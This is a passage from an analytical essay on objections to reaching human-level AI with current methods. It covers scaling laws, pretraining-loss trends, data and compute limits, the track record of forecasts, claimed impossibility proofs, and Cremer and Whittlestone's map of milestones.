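N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to GPT-3 and to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions.

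| | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with twice the data | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.91 |

Doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%, since it multiplies the term by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much data, and halving it again takes another 12 times as much. The exact figures are uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, they got a β of about 0.37, which would make the cut from each doubling 22%.

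### Why a lower loss need not bring a missing ability

The loss is an average over every token, and any given ability is irrelevant to most tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on understanding cause and effect, and a network's probability for the right answer on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Its loss falls by only ln(9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. Doubling Chinchilla's data should reduce its loss by over a hundred times as much, and all of that reduction could come from better guesses about names and spelling.

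Forecasters therefore can't use a scaling law to predict when a given ability will appear. In an imagined conversation in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forecaster can extrapolate the trend in perplexity but has no idea when models will solve Winograd schemas or what they will be able to do next.

A low loss on one kind of text also does not guarantee a low loss on another. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured models separately on 585 kinds of text, from a newspaper's website to a forum about depression.

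A model could lack some abilities even at the lowest possible loss. A network with unlimited weights could be trained on two lights that always go on and off together until its loss reached that minimum, and still not have learned whether one light controls the other. This doesn't refute Branwen, because internet text includes reports of experiments, which can reveal causes.

### Progress while the loss stood still

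In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. Expert opinion is weak evidence here, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that even people in the same organization, with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines.

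The pretraining losses that OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026 are better evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI progress comes mostly from training better predictors of data. The measurements use code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

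The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the change to reasoning models. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

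Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. This would make sense if each company's progress sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

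Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. It compares 19 open-weight reasoning models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best scores overall rose by 13.3. So about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

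The survey respondents may therefore have been right that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough. But reinforcement learning was already familiar in 2019, so its success counts against the 2019 objections too. Developers also scaled up both reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning that models do before answering. The contributions of scale and method to this progress are hard to separate, because some methods bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one using 100,000 times as much computing power.

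*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) argues that scaling improves models predictably but doesn't give them reliable compositional reasoning. According to the paper, models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have exact concepts and rules. Epoch AI's results fit this explanation, but they fit equally well with the simpler one that developers trained models most heavily where answers are easy to check.

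### The drop in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that each further reduction should take more compute than the last, so the acceleration needs an explanation.

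OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall should not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. Newer models also train on more code, which might improve their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's results were much the same for code, web text and other material, so the extra code probably matters little.

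The record plots loss against the date, and Raschka would like it plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

Methods have mattered in the past. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The datasets grew, but their makers also got much better at choosing what to include. Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room for nearly everything.

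In December, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Pachocki extrapolates OpenAI's loss to between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what models could do at that level. Nobody knows how low the loss on OpenAI's code could go, which is the value of E in the formula.

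### Running out of text

Even if scaling would work, developers might be unable to scale far enough. Unlike the claim that the methods lack some capacity, this objection depends on prices and quantities that change every year.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Patel and Han now describe leading models as pretrained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the stock may already be nearly used up.

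Running out of text is less alarming than it sounds, because the scaling law suggests that more text would not help much by then. With 300 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's data term is only 0.036, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla. Doubling the tokens would reduce the loss by just 0.006. This extrapolates the formula far beyond the data behind it, and a small reduction in loss could still bring an important ability.

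Developers can also have models write new training data. This risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a new model trained only on those sentences could not learn it.

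Developers can reduce the risk by checking the output, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof's proofs, or by generating it from reliable information. Belova and colleagues propose generating examples from formal logic and databases of established facts, so that the new text adds something the model didn't already know. Patel and Han say synthetic data is clearly in wide use at AI companies, but did not test how well it replaces human text. It should work best where computers can check the results, and developers there would be limited by computing power instead of data.

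### Chips, electricity and money

The supply of computing power is still growing fast, but less fast than before. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a developer divides computing power optimally between a larger network and more data, Hoffmann's formula implies that the two penalty terms together shrink in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15. If the computing power per training run grew 2.5-fold a year, the penalties would shrink by about 13% a year, compared with 24% for sixfold growth.

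Those chips need electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would double their annual use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment to limit growth. Epoch AI put the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. Running constantly, it would use about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so the projected increase could supply about 60 such sites.

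Belova and colleagues point out that most of the energy now goes into running models instead of training them, and that reasoning models use far more energy per question than other models. This matters under AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. A model could gain every capacity that current models lack and still not meet this definition because its answers cost too much.

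Much of the money for scaling is borrowed. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Reuters report *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". AI revenue is also large. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). But if lenders lost confidence, scaling could slow for years even if the methods still worked.

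### Whether data efficiency would remove the limits

The shortage of text is part of the data-hunger objection, since either needing less data or finding more would resolve it. The 300 trillion tokens of available text contain about as many words as two million people hear by the age of 13, so a learner that needed much less data would not run out.

Greater data efficiency would reduce the need for chips, electricity and money only if it also saved computing power. The computing power needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the network's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so a network of the same size that needed a thousandth of the data could train with a thousandth of the computing power. But a method that learned from a thousandth of the examples might do a thousand times as much computation on each, and it would then use as many chips as before.

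The cost of running a model wouldn't necessarily fall either. A model that had learned everything it knew from one shelf of books could still need hours of expensive reasoning to answer a question.

The limits on chips, electricity and money are distinct from data hunger. A system could overcome data hunger and still be too expensive to train or use, and cheap electricity would not help in a field with only a handful of recorded cases. A general gain in computing efficiency would ease all three limits at once, but developers would probably spend much of the savings on larger models and reach the same limits again with more capable systems.

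## Track-record arguments and impossibility proofs

A forecaster can argue for pessimism from the history of AI research without knowing how a neural network works. Philosophers and computer scientists have also tried to prove that no machine could reach human level, whatever method its designers used. Neither kind of argument depends on AI lacking a particular ability, or on data, chips or money running out.

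### Three lessons from history

The three outside-view arguments on the list from AI Impacts reason from different classes of cases:

- *Lack of progress.* The cases are tasks that AI researchers set themselves decades ago. Many remain unsolved, so the remaining tasks will probably take a long time too.
- *Past predictions.* The cases are earlier predictions that the methods of the day would reach human level. All of them were wrong, so the same prediction about current methods is probably wrong.
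- *Other fields.* The cases are hard problems in the rest of science. Several took a century or more, so human-level AI might too.

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks gives the example of gravitational waves. Einstein predicted them in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched a way to detect them in 1967, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is harder and will take hundreds of years.

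The history of AI alone doesn't support such a long wait. Suppose every year has the same chance of success, and we start with no idea what that chance is. A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, as m/(n + m + 1). Brooks counted 62 years of failure by 2018, which gives a 61% chance of success within the next hundred years.

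The answer also depends on whether we count years or research effort. If effort doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as much effort as all previous years combined. Counting effort would therefore have given about even odds of human-level AI by 2023, from the same history.

The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against current methods than it looks. A successful method would have ended the series of failures, so every attempt before it would have failed, just as every key on a ring fails until one opens the door. The failures do show that researchers' confidence is a poor guide, which is roughly the conclusion Chalmers draws. But that mainly weakens the case for optimism, and AI Impacts meant to leave arguments of that kind off its list.

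The argument from other fields depends heavily on which fields we choose. Physicists, for example, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them.

The arguments from unsolved tasks and failed predictions largely rely on the same evidence. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. The prediction failed because machines still couldn't do many of the tasks in those jobs. The argument from other fields uses separate evidence, such as the time it took to detect gravitational waves, which didn't depend on AI research.

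### Counting one failure twice

The argument from unsolved tasks also shares evidence with the objections about missing abilities. Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* describes seven things that AI could hardly do in 2018, including handling objects, reading a book, finding out what is wrong with a house, and writing or debugging a program. Brooks attributes the failure to read books to a lack of common sense. AI Impacts cites the essay for both the common-sense objection and the lack of progress.

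Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods will fail to reach human level. The forecaster then learns that no machine can read a book with understanding, and judges this twice as likely if the methods will fail as if they will succeed. The forecaster's probability of failure should rise to 67%. If the forecaster counts the same evidence twice, once as a lack of common sense and again as a lack of progress, it rises to 80%.

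A track-record argument could still hold even if AI overcame every obstacle that critics have named. Researchers have often solved what looked like the hard part and then found that something else was missing. Brooks recalls that a program by James Slagle did better than MIT undergraduates on a calculus exam in 1961, but no general mathematical ability followed. A forecaster who has seen this happen several times has some reason to expect obstacles that nobody has yet named.

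This is the most useful part of the outside view, because a list of known problems can't include unknown ones. It should weaken as machines do more of what people do, since fewer abilities remain that an unknown obstacle could block.

### Forecasts that were too slow

If past overestimates of AI count as evidence, past underestimates should too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the results. Todd made the first two forecasts in it, and most other forecasters expected even less progress.

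| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

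The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was 2054. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof. P versus NP, which Brooks had used as an example of how long hard thinking can take, is also a Millennium Prize problem.

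These forecasts probably went wrong for the same reason. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether that would last. Anyone who guessed that it wouldn't was bound to predict too little progress on many questions at once, so the table is weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. Forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

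By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one success among the five famous predictions that had been settled as of August 2026. The successful prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

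*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The boldest forecasts were therefore too fast, but the typical forecasts in surveys were too slow, so whether people seem to overestimate AI depends on which forecasts one reads.

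### How Brooks's predictions fared

Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every year since. The table combines *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* with a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (both Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
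| A conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 or later | Not yet achieved |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 or later | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot in commercial use that carries packages from a van into a house | 2028 or later | No plausible demonstration |
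| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 or later | Still open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | 2048 or later | Still open |

The predictions about robots have held up well, and Brooks now thinks some were too hopeful. But most of the predictions give only an earliest date, so they can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 remains correct if it happens in 2029 or never. Such successes show that progress in robotics has been slow, but we can't infer from them whether human-level AI is ten years away or three hundred.

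Brooks also judges whether the predictions came true. In the 2018 list, Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not pick up and drop off passengers anywhere in a service area before 2032. Waymo's taxis seem to do this already, but Brooks doesn't count them as truly driverless because remote staff can tell the cars what to do. Some evidence supports this view. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for human confirmation and blocked intersections.

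Brooks's prediction of a "next big thing" is harder to accept as a success. He got the date right, and acknowledges that he did not foresee language models. But language models are deep neural networks, as he explains in the same post, so they are hardly "beyond deep learning". Their design dates from 2017, so researchers already had the method when Brooks made the prediction. It went much further than expected, which counts against the 2019 objections to current methods.

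Brooks was most clearly wrong about programming. In 2018 he wrote that AI systems able to understand, debug and write code were "not even in the same galaxy". Eight years later, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week.

Brooks's record and Todd's scores both suggest that the direction of forecasting errors depends on the field. Forecasters expected too little progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and even a pessimist expected too much of robots. A reference class that treats all of AI as one field hides this difference.

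### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

A sound proof that human-level AI is impossible would make the track record irrelevant. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), tried to prove that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast for any realistic computer. The proof has five steps:

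1. Suppose an engineer can freely collect examples of situations and of what people did in them. The engineer must find, in a feasible amount of time, a program of limited length that chooses suitable behavior more often than random guessing would.
2. The program needs only a tiny advantage. If it takes n bits to describe a situation, an advantage of 1/n² would be enough. With 1,000 bits, that is one in a million. If a tenth of all possible behaviors would be suitable, a program that is right 10.0001% of the time passes.
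3. Now take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can always do this.
4. Suppose the engineer had an efficient learning method that always worked. Anyone could give it the labeled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behavior, and then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat a coin toss, the labels followed a pattern. If it didn't, they were unpredictable.
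5. This would be an efficient solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which can't exist. The learning method therefore can't exist either.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, identifies the flaw in the proof. The proof's first step is about human behavior, but its fourth requires a method that works on any data a computer can generate efficiently. A method might learn human behavior very well and still fail on Hirahara's strings, because human behavior has much structure that arbitrary data lacks. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves.

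Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. With "photograph" in place of "situation" and "label" in place of "behavior", it would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the hardest cases are. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is NP-complete, but it becomes easy if each condition involves only two variables. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behavior is among the hard cases.

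One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms whose results look unpredictable, such as those that encrypt messages. A learner that saw only the results might never work out the method. But people usually need pen and paper for such calculations, and the data could include their intermediate steps, or a program that does the calculation. Guerzhoy claims that nobody has proved human behavior unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have proved it learnable.

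Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys" that distort our understanding of the mind. Even if they are right, this is mainly a warning to psychologists. A decoy that did every job as well as a person would still be human-level AI by AI Impacts' standard.

### Too little knowledge or too little time

The proof resembles the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that a learner needs some prior knowledge. Both rule out a learner that succeeds at everything, but not one that starts with assumptions suited to its environment. The obstacle in this proof is a shortage of time, rather than the shortage of information in the no-free-lunch theorems.

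Suppose some 1,000-bit program can predict the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance. By the learning bound used for the allergy diaries, about 13,900 examples are enough to ensure that any 1,000-bit program that fits all of them is reliable. The learner doesn't need much data, but it still has to find such a program among roughly 10^301 candidates, and Hirahara's result implies that no efficient method always succeeds.

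Prior knowledge would reduce both the data and the computation required. If the right program were known to be among a particular million, the learner would need only about 336 examples and could quickly test every candidate. The need for data and the difficulty of computation can therefore have the same remedy, but neither problem is a special case of the other, since a learner can have all the data it needs and still have no feasible way to use it.

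Children learn much of human behavior within a few years, which shows that the right starting point for learning it exists. Van Rooij and colleagues can't easily reply that brains escape the limits on computation, since they consider it useful to understand human cognition as a form of computation. But children don't show that engineers can find an equally good starting point, or that current methods already have one. The original objection about innate knowledge therefore remains, and settling it requires evidence about actual learning systems rather than a theorem about arbitrary data.

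### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that human-level AI is impossible for any software that anyone might ever invent. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behavior.
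4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and say overcoming the obstacle would take a bigger advance in mathematics than the invention of calculus. They don't think machines can match even a crow's general intelligence.

The second and third premises are the weakest. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to human-level AI, but their definition of it also includes a machine that copes with the world's problems about as well as people do, and a machine might do that without working like a brain. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, although nobody gave it a model of a player's brain.

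The third premise wrongly equates predicting a particular system with behaving as well as it does. Nobody can predict exactly what a friend will say next, but most of us can still hold a conversation with one. A weather simulation can't predict which days will be wet next spring, but it can generate realistic spring weather. To show that human-level AI is impossible, the argument would have to rule out every machine that behaves as competently as a person, not just those that predict what a given person will do.

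One chapter of the book argues that machines will not master human language, so part of its case can be tested. The evidence since the book was published has gone against that claim. Even Brooks wrote at the start of 2023 that the performance of ChatGPT and similar programs, though inconsistent, "pushes way past the old comparisons" of the Turing test. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fluent conversation is not full mastery, but they would then need to name something people do in conversation that machines still can't.

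### Questions that every model gets wrong

Another kind of impossibility argument uses computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate at all. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses it to prove that every language model must give some false answers.

Their first proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines a "correct" answer to each question that differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. If model 7 answers "yes" to question 7, the correct answer is "no". Every model is then wrong about at least one question, whatever its network design or training method.

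A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model, but its printed proof has a mistake. The proof matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. Matching the questions with models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix the proof.

Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Mohsin and colleagues infer that any model that always answers "yes" or "no" will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

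These limits are real, but they apply to people too. No person can solve the halting problem for every program. Brooks notes that programmers rely on rules of thumb and mental simulations, which give them some confidence that a program will work but not a proof. A machine could do the same, or report that it can't determine the answer.

Infinitely many errors can also be very rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. A model that was wrong only about powers of ten would make infinitely many mistakes and still be far more reliable than any person. The argument would rule out human-level AI only if the unavoidable errors were common in tasks that people do well, and the theorems don't show this.

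### What a sound proof would imply

If any of these proofs showed that no machine can reach human-level intelligence, it would follow that current methods can't. But the other objections would still not be special cases of that proof, because a general limit doesn't explain specific failures. For example, the complexity of the brain doesn't explain why a network forgets how to add one when it learns to add two.

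Calling every objection a case of "failing to emulate a brain" is as uninformative as calling each one a case of "not being intelligent enough". A complete emulation of a person would have common sense, learn continually and overcome all the other objections, but so would any human-level AI.

Researchers have also fixed some of the problems on the list, such as using new words in combinations, without modeling a brain, so those problems were not general limits on machines. Robots' difficulty with picking up eggs would remain even if someone refuted Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

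## Experts' forty limitations and a map of how they depend on each other

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked 25 experts what was holding deep learning back. They named forty limitations. Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge, later mapped how progress on one limitation might help with others. AI systems have since gained several of the abilities on the map, so the map can now be partly tested.

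### How Cremer chose the experts

Earlier surveys had asked AI researchers when human-level AI would arrive. Some were confident that it would take less than a decade, while others gave it only a 10% chance of arriving before 2100. Forecasts like these don't show why people disagree, so Cremer asked for reasons instead.

Cremer divided potential interviewees by discipline, rank, and whether they worked in a university or a company, then picked people in each group whose work seemed most relevant. Fifteen of the 25 worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two mathematicians, two cognitive psychologists, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer preferred people who lived nearby or already knew the debate about human-level AI. Cremer aimed to collect as many different arguments as possible, so the interviews can't show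 how common any of them was.

Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer asked questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. The standard was a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically useful tasks. This is a lower standard than AI Impacts uses.

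Cremer listed each limitation in the expert's own terms and left the list unsorted, so Cremer acknowledged that some entries may be the same problem under different names.

### Using the same point for opposite conclusions

Cremer looked for the source of the experts' disagreement by identifying points that optimists and pessimists both used, but to support opposite conclusions. The five points were abstraction, generalisation, causal models, the emergence of planning, and intervention. Cremer did all the interviewing and sorting alone, so another researcher might have drawn up a different list. The method could also miss a serious weakness that all the experts agreed on.

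The dispute about abstraction is whether networks form general concepts or only pick up surface features. Optimists thought networks succeeded because they found useful representations without help from human experts, while pessimists thought networks lacked abstract representations. More recently, *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023) reported that simple networks develop abstract representations when they learn several tasks, whether from labeled examples or by reinforcement learning. This result favors the optimists, although the large image models that Uselis and colleagues examined only partly had this kind of structure.

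On generalisation, optimists were impressed that trained networks handled test data so well. Pessimists replied that networks needed disproportionately more data for each new feature. Both can be right, because test data usually comes from the training distribution. Cremer suspected that the experts meant different things by "generalisation", in which case they may have disagreed less than it seemed.

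Later measurements can still support both sides. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, estimate that 20–60% of language models' apparent reasoning on most tasks is memorization, judging by how much their scores fall on newly written problems. If a score falls from 80 to 56, a pessimist can emphasize the 30% loss and an optimist the 70% that remains.

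The dispute about causal models combines three questions: whether human-level AI needs compact models that explain its environment, whether deep learning can build them, and whether doing so is practical. Optimists can reject the need for such models or argue that networks will learn them. Similarly, some optimists in Cremer's study expected deep learning systems to learn grammar and abstract representations, while others thought intelligence might not require them.

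The experts' disagreement about scale extended to whether planning would emerge in networks trained in complex enough environments. Optimists thought larger networks might develop new skills such as planning, while pessimists seldom believed more data and computing power would be enough.

Intervention means learning by acting in a complex, real environment. The experts disagreed about whether deep learning could support this and whether it would need to. Even a network that could learn by acting might get the same knowledge from other people's experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues later showed on a small scale.

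Leech and colleagues add sample efficiency to the five disputes, asking whether deep learning will ever learn from a few examples as people do. The experts' limitations already included it as "efficient learning".

### From limitations to milestones

In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* turned the forty limitations in Cremer's list into 34 milestones, abilities that machines still had to acquire. The table shows the closest matches to the inside-view objections from AI Impacts.

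| AI Impacts objection | Closest milestones |
|---|---|
| Innate knowledge | None |
| Data hunger | Efficient learning; scalability; learning from inaccessible data |
| Causal models | Causal reasoning; positing unobservables |
| Compositionality | Disentanglement (separating an observation into parts and recombining them) |
| Symbolic rules | Variable binding (attaching symbols to what the system has learned) |
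| Hierarchical structure | Hierarchical decomposition; grammar |
| Transfer learning | Cross-domain generalisation; analogical reasoning |
| Common sense | Common sense |

Some milestones don't belong in a list of obstacles to human-level performance. One is conscious perception, which concerns inner experience. Another is interpretability, researchers' ability to understand what happens inside a network, because a machine could do every job as well as a person and still be impossible to interpret.

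The next step is to draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. Cremer and Whittlestone call the milestones with the most outgoing arrows "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. If machines reach one of these, several other milestones may soon follow.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, and they describe it as preliminary and one of many possible maps. An earlier survey found that experts considered many different connections between AI milestones plausible. Ideally, a varied group of experts would draw the arrows, discuss their disagreements and vote on the final map.

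They also left out how strong each connection is. In a fuzzy cognitive map, the type they used, each milestone has a value from 0 to 1 for how far machines have reached it, and each arrow can have a weight. Without weights, the number of arrows can be misleading. Suppose reaching one milestone raises the chance of five other abilities by 2 percentage points each, while reaching a second raises the chance of two other abilities by 30 points each. The first milestone looks more important because it has more arrows, but its total effect is much smaller.

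The map produced two candidates for canaries:

- *Symbol-like representations:* representing observations as abstract, separate parts that a system can recombine and use in rules. Cremer and Whittlestone expected this to help with grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- *Flexible memory:* storing knowledge in a form that the system can recognize, retrieve and reuse in new situations.

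*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a later version of the work, adds positing unobservables, which is the ability to use concepts that aren't directly visible, such as number or intention. On the map, forming abstract concepts helps with positing unobservables, which helps with causal reasoning. For example, a doctor who has the concept of a germ can suppose that unseen germs are present, then ask what they cause.

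None of these arrows makes one milestone a special case of another, because an arrow marks at most a prerequisite.

### The six arrows around flexible memory

Cremer and Whittlestone explain one part of the map in detail. A robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen can illustrate each of its six arrows:

- *From symbol-like representations to flexible memory.* Raw observations take up too much space, so the system has to compress them. The robot should remember "eggs, second shelf" instead of a video of the fridge.
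- *From flexible memory to reinterpretation.* If the jar marked "sugar" turns out to contain salt, the robot has to find and correct what it remembered about the jar.
- *From flexible memory to learning from changing data.* The family keeps moving things, so the robot has to update its memory of where they are.
- *From flexible memory to continual learning.* The robot has to add new recipes to the ones it already knows.
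- *From flexible memory to brittle environments,* where feedback is slow or unclear. Bread may fail to rise hours after a mistake, and the robot can work out the cause only if it remembers what it did.
- *From flexible memory to analogical reasoning.* To see that a wok works somewhat like a frying pan, the robot has to recall what frying pans are like.

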